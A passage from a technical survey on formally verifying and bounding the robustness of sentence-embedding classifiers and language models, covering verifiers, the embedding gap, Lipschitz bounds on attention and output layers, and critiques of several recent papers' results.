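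This is a narrow test. Random replacement often breaks the grammar, as when "good relations" becomes "than relations", so a high success rate may reflect sensitivity to odd sentences more than to meaning. The edits did not include reversals. The test also used raw vectors from a GPT-style model for comparison, the kind most prone to crowding, rather than a trained sentence encoder.

The ratio could not serve as d in any case, because it rises with similarity and is zero divided by zero for two identical texts. Its inverse, d_out/d_in, is the output change per unit of input change, which L is meant to limit, so the ratio is better suited to measuring a model's sensitivity than to defining how far apart two prompts are. The requirement of equal length also rules out most real paraphrases. The two questions about boiling water have ten and eleven words, so they would meet it only if they happened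 to split into the same number of tokens.

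## Proofs for classifiers built on sentence embeddings

Testing can refute graded invariance but cannot prove it. For small classifiers, a program called a verifier can prove a related property for infinitely many inputs. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) study a classifier N that takes a sentence embedding from a frozen encoder E, which training no longer changes, and returns one score per class. If a verifier proves that N gives the same class to every point in some region of the embedding space, the proof covers every text that E maps into that region.

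Casadio and colleagues want to use N as a filter in front of a chatbot. When a user asks whether the chatbot is human, or asks for medical advice, N should detect the question so that a rule-based program can reply instead of the language model. They leave the language model unverified because even the best verifiers handle only tens of millions of parameters.

Running N is enough to classify a text we already have. A proof is useful for texts nobody has tried, so its value depends on how many of those texts fall in the verified regions.

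### What a verifier does with a region

A verifier takes a network, a region and a class, and searches the region for a point that the network assigns to a different class. It verifies the region by proving that no such point exists. Verification corresponds to a local threshold form of graded invariance with zero tolerance, applied to the predicted class instead of the output distribution.

These networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so it has two cases. Once the case for every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is linear. A complete verifier such as Marabou works through the combinations of cases, skipping those it can rule out early. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier such as ERAN computes a range that is sure to contain every output. This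 is faster, but if the range is too wide, the verifier can neither prove nor refute the property.

A tiny network from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges puts the output between 0 and 3. But the output never exceeds 2, because it equals 2x₁ when x₁ is at least x₂ and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. A verifier that only adds ranges therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 2.5, while one that splits the problem into these two cases can.

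### A certified radius from the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz bound gives a verified region without any search. Suppose the scores satisfy ‖N(u) − N(v)‖ ≤ L·‖u − v‖ for all embeddings u and v, with straight-line distance on both sides. Let c be the class with the highest score at u, and let the margin m be its lead over the runner-up. Write Δ for the change in scores, N(v) − N(u). For any other class j, the lead of c at v is

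N_c(v) − N_j(v) = [N_c(u) − N_j(u)] + (Δ_c − Δ_j).

The term in square brackets is at least m. For a Δ of given length, the last term is most harmful when the score of c falls and that of j rises by equal amounts, and it then equals −√2·‖Δ‖. Since ‖Δ‖ is at most L·‖u − v‖, the lead at v is at least m − √2·L·‖u − v‖. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

‖u − v‖ < m/(√2·L).

With a margin of 2 and L = 10, every text whose embedding lies within 0.14 of u gets the same class.

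If the outputs are probabilities and the bound uses total variation, the radius is m/(2L), because each probability can change by at most the total variation, so the margin between two of them can shrink by at most twice that. For the question about boiling water, with a margin of 0.6 and L = 1.5, this again gives a distance of 0.2.

The derivation requires an upper bound on L. One bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector, since a ReLU never increases a distance. In the tiny network, both layers have a factor of √2, so the bound is 2, which is the true value of L. In larger networks the bound is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Verifiers examine the region itself, so they can often certify larger regions than this formula can.

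### Small cubes and large cubes

Casadio and colleagues trained a classifier for each of two tasks. The R-U-A-Robot dataset contains 6,800 questions and remarks, such as "Are you a robot?" and "I'm a man, what about you?". Half count as questions about the chatbot's identity, including 680 unclear cases the researchers added to be cautious. The medical dataset contains 2,917 queries from Reddit, of which 1,417 are medical. Each classifier had 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs. The classifiers were right on 93.6% and 94.5% of test sentences, respectively.

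They then placed a cube around the embedding of each identity question or medical query in the training data. A cube of half-width ε contains every point whose coordinates each differ from the centre's by at most ε. They measured verifiability, the share of regions that the verifier can prove, and generalisability, the share of new sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions. The new sentences came from automatic edits to the originals, such as typing errors, dropped words and changed word order.

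| Task | Half-width | Cubes verified by ERAN | New sentences inside the cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Medical queries | 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Robot questions | 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Medical queries | 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |

ERAN could prove nearly all the small cubes, but they contained almost no new sentences. On the medical task, just 10 of 11,209 edited queries fell inside one. In 30 dimensions, a cube's corners are √30 times as far from the centre as its half-width, so the small cubes extend to a distance of 0.027 and the large ones to 0.27. (These distances refer to the classifier's 30 inputs and are not directly comparable with distances between full embeddings.)

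The last column overstates the protection that the large cubes provide, because it counts sentences in all cubes, including those ERAN did not verify. For robot questions, the proofs at half-width 0.05 cover none of the 38.47%. Some failures were due to ERAN, not the classifiers. Marabou verified 37.96% of the large medical cubes, but only 1.79% of the large robot cubes.

### Regions built from rewordings

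A cube extends equally far in every direction, including directions in which no rewording moves the embedding. Casadio and colleagues therefore built regions from actual edits. They embedded a sentence together with several altered versions, rotated the axes to match the directions in which these points vary most, and took the smallest box that contains them all. The convex hull would be the tightest shape, with no empty corners, but it takes too much computation in 30 dimensions.

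They used six kinds of word-level edit for robot questions and rewrites from Polyjuice for medical queries. Polyjuice is a small language model that generates counterfactual variants of a sentence, which need not keep its meaning.

| Regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot, boxes from word edits | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
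| Medical, cubes of half-width 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes from Polyjuice | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The boxes were better than the cubes on every measure. Smaller size cannot explain this, since the robot boxes had about the same average volume as the cubes and the medical boxes were about 200 times as large. The gain in coverage is less convincing because the new sentences included the same kinds of edits used to define the boxes, so a box was likely to contain them. A test with rewordings from an independent source would be more informative.

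Training the classifier on these regions raised verifiability much further. At each training step, the method searches a sentence's box for the point the classifier handles worst and adjusts the classifier to get that point right. The table compares the share of boxes that Marabou verified under this method and under simpler kinds of training.

| Training | Robot, boxes from word edits | Medical, boxes from Polyjuice |
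|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Altered sentences added to the training data | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Worst points in cubes of half-width 0.05 | 41.93% | 66.22% |
| Worst points in boxes | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Test accuracy fell by only about one percentage point with the last method. Adding the altered sentences themselves did not help, probably because the classifier then learned to handle only a few points in each box, while a proof has to cover all of them. Casadio and colleagues attribute the success mainly to the knowledge of meaning in the boxes, but the figures only partly support this. Training on plain cubes achieved most of the gain for robot questions, and it worked almost as well as training on Polyjuice boxes for medical boxes built from typing errors (79.32% and 81.94%).

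The choice of verifier mattered as much as the training. For the best medical classifier, αβ-CROWN verified 88.41% of the Polyjuice boxes, Marabou 82.24%, ERAN 57.36% and CORA 29.10%. CORA reached 55.73% when it used zonotopes, which have slanted sides and fit the points more closely than boxes. αβ-CROWN and Marabou are both complete in principle, so Marabou probably ran out of time before deciding at least 6% of the boxes. A low verifiability score therefore does not show that a classifier is unreliable, and scores from different verifiers are not comparable.

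### The embedding gap

A proof about N applies to points rather than to the sentences its users care about. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Most points in a region are not the embedding of any sentence, so much of a verifier's work is on inputs that can never occur. The encoder may also map a sentence with a different meaning into the region.

In their example, a region surrounds the embedding of the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". The chatbot Vicuna reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the reworded question's embedding lies in the region, a verified classifier N is guaranteed to label it as a question about identity. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that N gives the same class to every point in the region. Whether that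 class is right for every sentence whose embedding lies there depends on the encoder and on how the region was drawn.

For a filter meant to catch sensitive questions, such a mistake is mostly a nuisance, because the user gets a standard reply to a harmless question. If the verified class means "safe to answer", the same mistake lets through a dangerous question that was verified as safe.

To measure the problem, Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of another class. They built new boxes from typing errors, word edits and Vicuna's rewordings, and checked whether sentences from the opposite class, or edited versions of them, fell inside. In the worst case, this happened in 3 of 3,400 robot boxes, or 0.09%. It never happened in the 989 medical boxes. One of the sentences that fell inside a robot box was "You a chump", an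 edited version of "Are you a chump?".

Dividing by all 3,400 boxes understates the error rate. The counts differ between classifiers tested on the same boxes, which suggests that only verified boxes can contribute an error. In the worst case, Marabou verified 21.89% of the boxes, or about 744, and roughly 0.4% of those contained a wrong sentence. That is still low, but the intruders came from existing datasets, and nobody searched for sentences that would land in a box despite a different meaning. In the medical task, the opposite class consists of queries on other subjects, which any reasonable encoder places far away. Neither task tests pairs as close as an instruction and its reversal.

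The measure also misses errors in the rewordings themselves. Two annotators rated 290 pairs of original and altered sentences for similarity of meaning, grammar, and whether the altered sentence still belonged to the same class. One annotator judged the class wrong in 20% of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions and 1% of the rule-based edits of the same questions. The other judged it wrong in 24% and 5%. In one pair, a question asking whether "you" are a computer or a human was changed to ask whether "it" is a machine or a person. Both annotators rated the two questions as close in meaning but in different classes. Agreement on class was weak, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

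These faulty rewordings do not count towards the embedding error. A box built from a sentence and its rewordings contains all of them, and the calculation assumes that the rewordings belong to the original sentence's class. If a rewording has become a different question, the calculation still counts its presence in a verified box as successful coverage. The ratings suggest that this happens far more often than the 0.09% implies.

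Casadio and colleagues also tried to remove bad rewordings automatically by keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the original. With the smallest encoder, this raised verifiability from 15.92% to 21.89% for robot questions and from 70.61% to 73.47% for medical queries. However, the number of robot boxes with an embedding error rose from one to three. The filter relies on the same encoder whose mistakes it is meant to catch. It removed only 131 of 17,340 word-level edits of robot questions, so it must have kept nearly all the negations among them.

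The researchers treated negation as one of six word-level edits that preserve meaning. It turns "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" into "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?". This choice is defensible for the robot filter, since both questions call for the chatbot to disclose what it is. For medical queries, they left negation out because "no pain when straightening knee" may not belong to the same class as "pain when straightening knee". Whether an edit is harmless depends on the task, so a box that is suitable for the robot filter would be unsuitable for a model that has to answer the question yes or no.

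*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) also gives a check to run on an encoder before building regions. The check requires two explicit lists of edits to a text, one of harmless edits and one of edits that change the meaning, such as negations, changed quantities and swapped roles. The selective gap is the squared distance to the nearest meaning-changing edit minus the squared distance to the farthest harmless one. If the gap is positive, a ball around the text can contain every listed harmless edit and none of the listed edits that change the meaning, but this guarantees nothing about edits that are not on the lists. A positive gap is a weaker condition than graded invariance needs, because a classifier can switch abruptly between the two groups. For the sentence about research grants embedded with SONAR, the squared distances are 0.04 for the negation and 0.08 for the harmless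 edit, so the gap is −0.04 and the encoder fails the check.

Failed proofs are also hard to interpret because of the gap. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, drew similar boxes around toxic examples for three classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They verified only the final layer, which adds up the coordinates of the last hidden state with weights wᵢ and a constant b and converts the sum to a score. If coordinate i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest possible sum is

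Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b,

so the check is exact and needs no search. Every box contained a point that the classifier would label harmless. Kezins and colleagues describe these points as safety holes, but they could not convert them back into prompts. The lowest sum occurs at a corner of the box, which may be far from every real text. The result rules out a proof for these boxes without showing that any toxic prompt gets through.

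The choice of encoder also affects how much can be proved. After training and filtering, verified boxes based on the smallest encoder, with 22 million parameters, contained 70.6% of the edited medical queries but only 21.65% of the edited robot questions. With encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the verified boxes contained at most 25.48% and 13.52%. The larger encoders spread the rewordings of a sentence over much larger volumes, and Marabou could verify fewer of the resulting boxes. The filter therefore classifies most edited robot questions without a guarantee.

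### Checking two copies of a network

All of these proofs are local, so two nearly identical embeddings outside the regions may still get different classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* obtains global proofs by giving Marabou two copies of the same network. The copies have identical weights but separate variables for their inputs, neurons and outputs. With u and v as the two inputs, Marabou searches for values that satisfy three conditions together:

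- |uᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every coordinate i
- the network's confidence on u is above κ
- the predicted classes for u and v differ.

Confidence is the probability of the most likely class. Any solution is a pair of inputs that violates the property, so if Marabou shows that no solution exists, the property holds for all pairs.

Without the confidence condition, only a network that always predicts the same class could pass, for the same reason as with the ten small rewordings. The condition allows the predicted class to change near a class boundary as long as the network is unsure there. Graded invariance solves the same problem by letting the output shift gradually instead of using a threshold.

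The confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities using exponentials. Marabou cannot handle exponentials, so the method replaces softmax with straight-line segments. Apart from a small error from the segments, the approximation can understate the confidence for n classes by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

This error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a network at confidence κ, the verifier has to prove the property at κ minus the error. The soundness theorem also requires an approximate confidence above one half. With ten classes the error reaches 0.5, so there is no usable threshold. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, which is far outside this range.

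The tests used networks with up to 50 neurons on four tables of personal data, such as loan applications and census records. A network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending shows the effect of the approximation. Marabou took almost three hours to prove that changing a person's recorded ethnicity could not change a prediction made with confidence above 0.999. At a threshold of 0.99, it found a counterexample on which the network's true confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair in this sense at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the method cannot determine whether it is fair in between.

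Another result is probably vacuous. For the network trained on German loan applications, the paper reports robustness at every input distance once confidence is at least 0.75. Taken literally, this means that any input with confidence above 0.75 must have the same class as every other input. But Marabou found pairs with different classes at thresholds below 0.7, so the network uses both classes. On that reading, no input has confidence above 0.75, and the proof applies to nothing. The paper acknowledges that low-confidence networks can pass in this way. A global certificate is therefore informative only together with the share of real inputs that exceed the threshold.

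Newer methods handle larger networks by tracking the difference between the two copies directly. In the tiny network above, the simple ranges place each copy's output between 0 and 3, so subtracting one range from the other allows a difference of 3, however close the inputs are. If each input coordinate differs by at most 0.01 between the copies, each weighted sum differs by at most 0.02. A ReLU cannot increase that difference, so tracking it gives a bound of 0.04 on the output difference, compared with a true maximum of 0.02.

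Athavale and colleagues build their tool TwoSafe on this idea. By their count, the earlier method handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled a network with 500, another with six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 coordinates. They also weaken the confidence condition so that the classes must agree only if the network is confident on both inputs. The earlier condition counts a confident prediction next to an uncertain prediction of another class as a violation, so networks that seem secure can fail it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the same problem by splitting it into smaller cases, as complete verifiers do for single runs.

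The classifiers of Casadio and colleagues, with 128 hidden neurons and 30 inputs, are small enough for TwoSafe to handle, although TwoSafe's benchmarks include particle physics and activity recognition rather than text. A global proof for such a classifier would remove the need to choose regions, but the embedding gap would remain. If the embeddings of an instruction to withhold a drug and the opposite instruction are within the tolerance ε of each other, the proof would show that the classifier can never confidently assign the two instructions to different classes.

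## Bounds on a whole language model through its hidden states

The classifiers in the previous section take only a sentence embedding as input, so they always assign the same class to two texts with the same embedding. A language model takes tokens as input instead, so it isn't guaranteed to treat two such texts alike. Most attempts to bound a whole language model therefore measure distance in the model's own hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next.

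### The missing link between two distances

Let h(x) be the model's hidden state on text x. A bound in hidden states leads to graded invariance only if two inequalities hold:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ A · ‖h(x) − h(y)‖

‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ C · d(x, y).

Together, the two inequalities give graded invariance with L = A·C. The work below concerns the first. The second connects two separately trained networks, and no general result gives a value for C. No C is large enough if two texts have the same embedding but different hidden states, which can happen when the encoder cuts off the end of a long prompt.

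If all the embeddings differ, some C exists, but it tends to be large for a capable model. To respond correctly, the model has to distinguish "withhold the study drug" from "administer the study drug", but the drift guard's encoder placed such a pair only 0.28 apart. If the hidden states for the two instructions differ by 14, C is at least 50.

Using the model's own hidden state as the sentence embedding makes C equal to 1. But raw hidden states are often close together, and the distance would differ from model to model. Counting the edits between two texts requires no separate embedding network, but the resulting distance ignores meaning.

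### A first-order estimate of prompt sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, study how much the log-probability of the correct next token changes between two prompts with the same meaning. They treat the part of the model above a given layer as a smooth function of the hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for the two prompts, Δh = h₁ − h₀, and π(y | h) the probability of token y. A Taylor expansion around h₀ gives

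log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) = ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh + remainder,

where the gradient ∇ collects the slopes in all coordinates, and the remainder shrinks with the square of ‖Δh‖. Liu and Chu drop the remainder. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≲ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖Δh‖.

The gradient's length acts as a local Lipschitz constant around h₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact, but dropping the remainder makes the result an estimate. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−s)) for a single number s. At s = 5, the probability is 0.993 and the slope of its logarithm is 0.0067. For a move of 10, to s = −5, the estimated maximum change in log-probability is 0.067, but the actual change is 5.

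A certificate would need the largest gradient on the line from h₀ to h₁, which in this example is 0.993 and gives a valid bound of 9.9. Finding a guaranteed maximum is a verification problem that is already hard for verifiers on small classifiers, and a language model is much larger. Liu and Chu justify the approximation by saying that prompts with the same meaning are close, but their own measurements show that the hidden states can be far apart.

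The experiments covered 11 small open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They used 500 examples from each of four multiple-choice datasets and from Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. The main test used 12 templates for the questions, such as "Please answer the following question" and "You are a very helpful AI assistant."

On the ARC Challenge science questions, the difference between the hidden states of Llama3.2-3B rose from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but its product with the difference still rose, as it did in all 11 models and on every dataset. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning, unlike image classifiers, which cluster images of the same class.

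The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. For the image classifier, they scaled the vectors to length 1 before comparing them. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so a difference of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, their differences grow even when the angles between them stay the same. Judging whether 70 is large would also require the distance between hidden states for prompts that ask different questions.

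A high upper bound does not explain why outputs differ, since the outputs can be similar even when the bound is high. The estimates at different layers all concern the same change in output, so if they were valid bounds, the lowest one would be the most informative.

Some of the measured sensitivity may also be appropriate. Four of the templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter a natural next token. Others end with the text of the last option, after which a new line or a full sentence is just as natural. The letter's probability should differ between templates even if the model understands the question perfectly. This may also help explain why the paper found that templates accounted for more of the variation in the models' raw scores than the questions did, except in the two smaller GPT-2 models.

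### Which rewordings move the hidden state

Liu and Chu also compared seven kinds of edit by how far each moved the hidden state. Typing errors usually moved it farthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases, in which GPT-5.4 replaced only one, two or three words. Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenisation, because a typing error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces while a synonym leaves most tokens unchanged.

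Edits that shifted many tokens out of position always moved the hidden state more than edits that shifted a few. The paper contradicts itself on whether such shifts move the hidden state more than single synonym substitutions do. The main text reports larger movements for shifts, with an example from Qwen1.5-4B, while the appendix reports larger movements for synonyms in all cases. The effect of a synonym's position was also inconsistent. In the Qwen1.5 family, the hidden states of the smaller models moved more when the synonym was in the second half of the template, while those of the largest moved more when it was in the first half. Pythia and GPT-2 showed no such reversal with size.

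None of these comparisons includes the distance between sentence embeddings. Recording it for the same pairs would be easy and would give a ratio ‖Δh‖/d for each pair. The largest ratio in the sample is a lower bound on C. Typing errors are good candidates for high ratios, because they move the hidden state a lot but a reader would hardly notice them.

Within each model family, models with a higher average estimate tended to switch more often between correct and incorrect answers when the template changed, although each family has only two or three models.

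### Setting the difference to zero

To test whether the hidden-state difference causes the change in output, Liu and Chu ran the model on one prompt and overwrote its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from a second prompt. They then ran the remaining layers and compared the result with an ordinary run on the second prompt. The table gives the average gap in log-probability for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge and the corresponding ratio between the two probabilities.

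| Layer overwritten | Gap in log-probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| One quarter of the way up | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The gap shrank in every model and on every multiple-choice dataset, and shrank more at deeper layers. Liu and Chu take this to confirm that the difference has a causal role. But overwriting a deeper layer copies more of the second prompt's computation, so the outputs should get closer under almost any account of how the model works.

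With Δh = 0 the estimate predicts no change, yet at three quarters of the depth the probabilities still differ by a factor of two. This is probably because h is the vector at the last position only. Higher layers also use the vectors at earlier positions, which still came from the first prompt, so below the top layer the output is not a function of this h alone. A valid bound would have to include the hidden states at all positions, but two prompts of different lengths have different numbers of them.

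### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A certificate for the whole model would avoid the Taylor approximation by bounding each component and multiplying the constants. The difficult component is attention, the operation by which each position gathers information from the others. A layer computes a query, a key and a value for each position by multiplying the position's vector by three learned matrices. The output at one position is a weighted average of the values, and the weights are

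softmax(q·k₁/√m, …, q·kₙ/√m),

where q is that position's query, k₁ to kₙ are the keys, and m is their dimension.

The softmax's output changes by at most half as much as its input, so the softmax is not the obstacle to bounding the whole model. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves this limit, where many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1. If sᵢ is the i-th output, its slope is sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) with respect to its own input and −sᵢsⱼ with respect to any other input j. In the matrix of these slopes, the absolute values in row i add up to 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is at most ½. The matrix is symmetric, so the same limit holds for its columns, and a standard interpolation inequality extends the result to straight-line distance and the other usual norms.

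The trouble comes from the dot product between query and key, because both depend on the input. Take three positions whose vectors are single numbers, a, −a and t, and let each number serve as its own query, key and value. The output at the last position is

[a·exp(ta) − a·exp(−ta) + t·exp(t²)] / [exp(ta) + exp(−ta) + exp(t²)].

At t = 0 the output is 0 and its slope is (1 + 2a²)/3. One factor of a in a² comes from how fast the weight shifts from −a to a, and the other from how far apart those two values are. The slope is 67 when a = 10 and 6,667 when a = 100. With a = 100, moving t from 0 to 0.05 takes the output from 0 to about 99. Since a can be as large as we like, no single constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

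If every vector has a length of at most r, the slope is bounded, so a Lipschitz constant exists. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* cites a result in which this constant scales with the square root of the number of tokens, so a prompt 100 times as long can have a constant ten times as large.

Transformers usually keep vectors bounded by layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by √(variance + ε). The drawback is that its slope approaches 1/√ε, or about 316 for a typical ε of 10⁻⁵, when the coordinates are almost equal.

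Changing the attention formula can also make the bound finite. Nair tightens a bound for an earlier variant that rescales queries and keys to a common length before comparing them. The largest term in this bound grows with the square of the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, with every other factor set to 1, that term is about a million.

These constants multiply across layers. A layer that adds its result to its input has a constant of at most 1 + K, where K is the constant of the added part. Even with K = 1, the bound for a stack of 24 such layers is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

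### Training a transformer to have a small constant

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the product small from the start. After every training step, they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also changed the attention and how each layer's output is combined with its input, and removed layer normalisation. This worked well for a small image classifier, which had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for an ordinary classifier of the same accuracy. It also withstood larger adversarial changes to the images.

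Language was much harder. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 was 21.2% accurate on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match 39.4%, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large limits the output only when the input changes by less than about 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is far smaller than the gap between any two token vectors.

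The certificate is valid but too loose to be a useful measure of the model's actual sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case given by the product of constants. They combined the constants in the simplest way, and tighter methods exist.

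Even the bound below 10 would not establish graded invariance, because it applies to changes in the token vectors, and the inequality linking those changes to sentence embeddings is still missing.

### The Lipschitz-logit theorem

The last step of a language model is much easier to bound than the whole model. It turns the final hidden vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Semantic Smoothing* proves its bound on Kullback–Leibler divergence for processes with this structure. Let f and f′ be the embeddings of two contexts. The paper assumes that the logit of each token w equals g_w(f) plus an error of at most ε, and that g_w changes by at most L·‖f − f′‖ between the contexts.

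The errors can differ by up to 2ε, so each logit changes by at most

a = L‖f − f′‖ + 2ε.

A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum Z of all the exponentials. If no logit changes by more than a, then log Z changes by at most a as well. The log-probability of each token therefore changes by at most 2a. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average of such changes, so

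KL ≤ 2a = 2L‖f − f′‖ + 4ε.

The same assumption gives a better bound on total variation than the detour through Pinsker's inequality. Move all the logits steadily from their old values to their new ones, and let vᵢ be the total change in logit i. The probability pᵢ then changes at the rate pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄), where v̄ is the average of the changes weighted by the current probabilities. Total variation therefore grows no faster than half the average of |vᵢ − v̄|, and for numbers between −a and a that average is at most a. This gives

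total variation ≤ a/2 = ½L‖f − f′‖ + ε.

With a distance of 0.2, L = 1.5 and ε = 0, total variation is at most 0.15, whereas Pinsker's inequality gave 0.55. When ε = 0 and f is the sentence embedding, this bound is graded invariance for the next token with constant L/2.

That condition limits the theorem's usefulness, because the paper assumes that the process generating natural language is smooth and does not prove it for a particular model. If f is a transformer's own final vector, the assumption holds with ε = 0 and L equal to the length of the longest output vector. A token's output vector is the one whose dot product with f gives the token's logit. The distance in the bound is then between hidden states. At a distance of 70, like the one between Liu and Chu's templates in the last layers, the bound on total variation is informative only if L is below 0.029, though a final normalisation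 may change the scale.

If f comes from a sentence encoder, ε has to account for everything the encoder discards. Suppose an instruction and its reversal have the same embedding, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 to one and 0.05 to the other. The gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" changes by 5.9. Four error terms, each at most ε, have to add up to this change, so ε is at least 1.47 and the bound on total variation is vacuous at every distance.

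The paper's experiments do not measure ε. The paper uses the theorem to justify pooling word statistics from similar contexts. Each context is a single preceding word, and L is set to 5 in advance. For one standard model of word pairs, pooling over 50 similar words lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from about 310 to 295. Words with similar vectors thus tend to have similar successors, but this is weaker than a bound on every pair of contexts, and the contexts are much shorter than a prompt.

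### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, also study the last step. They introduce the Token Constraint Bound, which is meant to measure how far the final hidden state can move before the model's preferred next token changes significantly. Let oᵢ be the probability of token i, wᵢ its output vector, and μ the average of the output vectors weighted by their probabilities. If J is the matrix of slopes of the probabilities with respect to the hidden state, its overall size is exactly

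‖J‖ = √(Σᵢ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²).

The bound is δ = τ/‖J‖, where τ is the tolerated change in the probabilities, measured as a straight-line distance. The formula for ‖J‖ is proved, but a move shorter than δ keeps the change within τ only to first order, so the measure has the same weakness as Liu and Chu's estimate.

Staying within the tolerance τ also doesn't guarantee that the preferred token stays the same. Liu and colleagues set τ = 1 in all experiments. A shift from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8 has a length of 0.99, which is within this tolerance, but it changes the preferred token.

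The exact distance at which token k loses its lead is easy to compute, because logits are linear in the hidden state. If zₖ is the highest logit, the distance is the smallest value of

(zₖ − zⱼ)/‖wₖ − wⱼ‖

over all other tokens j. For two tokens whose output vectors are 1 apart, the two measures compare as follows:

| Probability of the preferred token | Token Constraint Bound | Exact distance to a change of token |
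|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.97 | 24 | 3.5 |
| 0.999 | 708 | 6.9 |

The Token Constraint Bound is too large in every row. In the first row, even the smallest change to the hidden state in the right direction changes the preferred token, but the bound gives a radius of 2.8.

The experiments with Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of tokens the model was choosing among, and at −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits. Under the bound, undecided predictions mostly count as stable in such a sample. The bound rose with the gap only in a second set of 360 high-confidence prompts, where the correlation was 0.62.

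For one mathematics problem, changing the prompt raised the Token Constraint Bound from 8.2 to 49,450, while the gap between the top two logits rose only from 3.25 to 11.29. If the output vectors are about equally far apart in both cases, the exact distance to the runner-up grew by a factor of 3.5 and the bound by a factor of about 6,000. The new prompt also changed the answer from correct to wrong, so the model's prediction was more stable when it was wrong.

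The measure may still be useful as a guide for rewriting prompts. Liu and colleagues revised prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound, then tested them under small changes such as synonyms and reordered examples. Worst-case accuracy was 0.65 for the revised prompts, 0.40 for prompts chosen for low perplexity, and 0.25 for the original prompts. The exact distance takes no more computation and would be a natural alternative to test.

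### Knowledge continuity

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, weaken the requirement itself. They bound the change in the model's loss instead of its output, and only on average. For an input x with correct label y, the volatility at layer k is the average of

|loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / dₖ(x, x′)

over other labelled inputs (x′, y′) from the data whose outputs differ from that of x. Here dₖ is the distance between the two hidden states at layer k. A model is ε-knowledge continuous at that layer if its average volatility is below ε.

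Using the loss removes a conflict in graded invariance. A model that correctly names the capitals of Austria and Australia with full confidence has zero loss on both questions, so the change of answer isn't penalized, no matter how close the questions are. But computing the loss requires knowing the correct answers, and a model that is equally wrong on two inputs also satisfies the bound.

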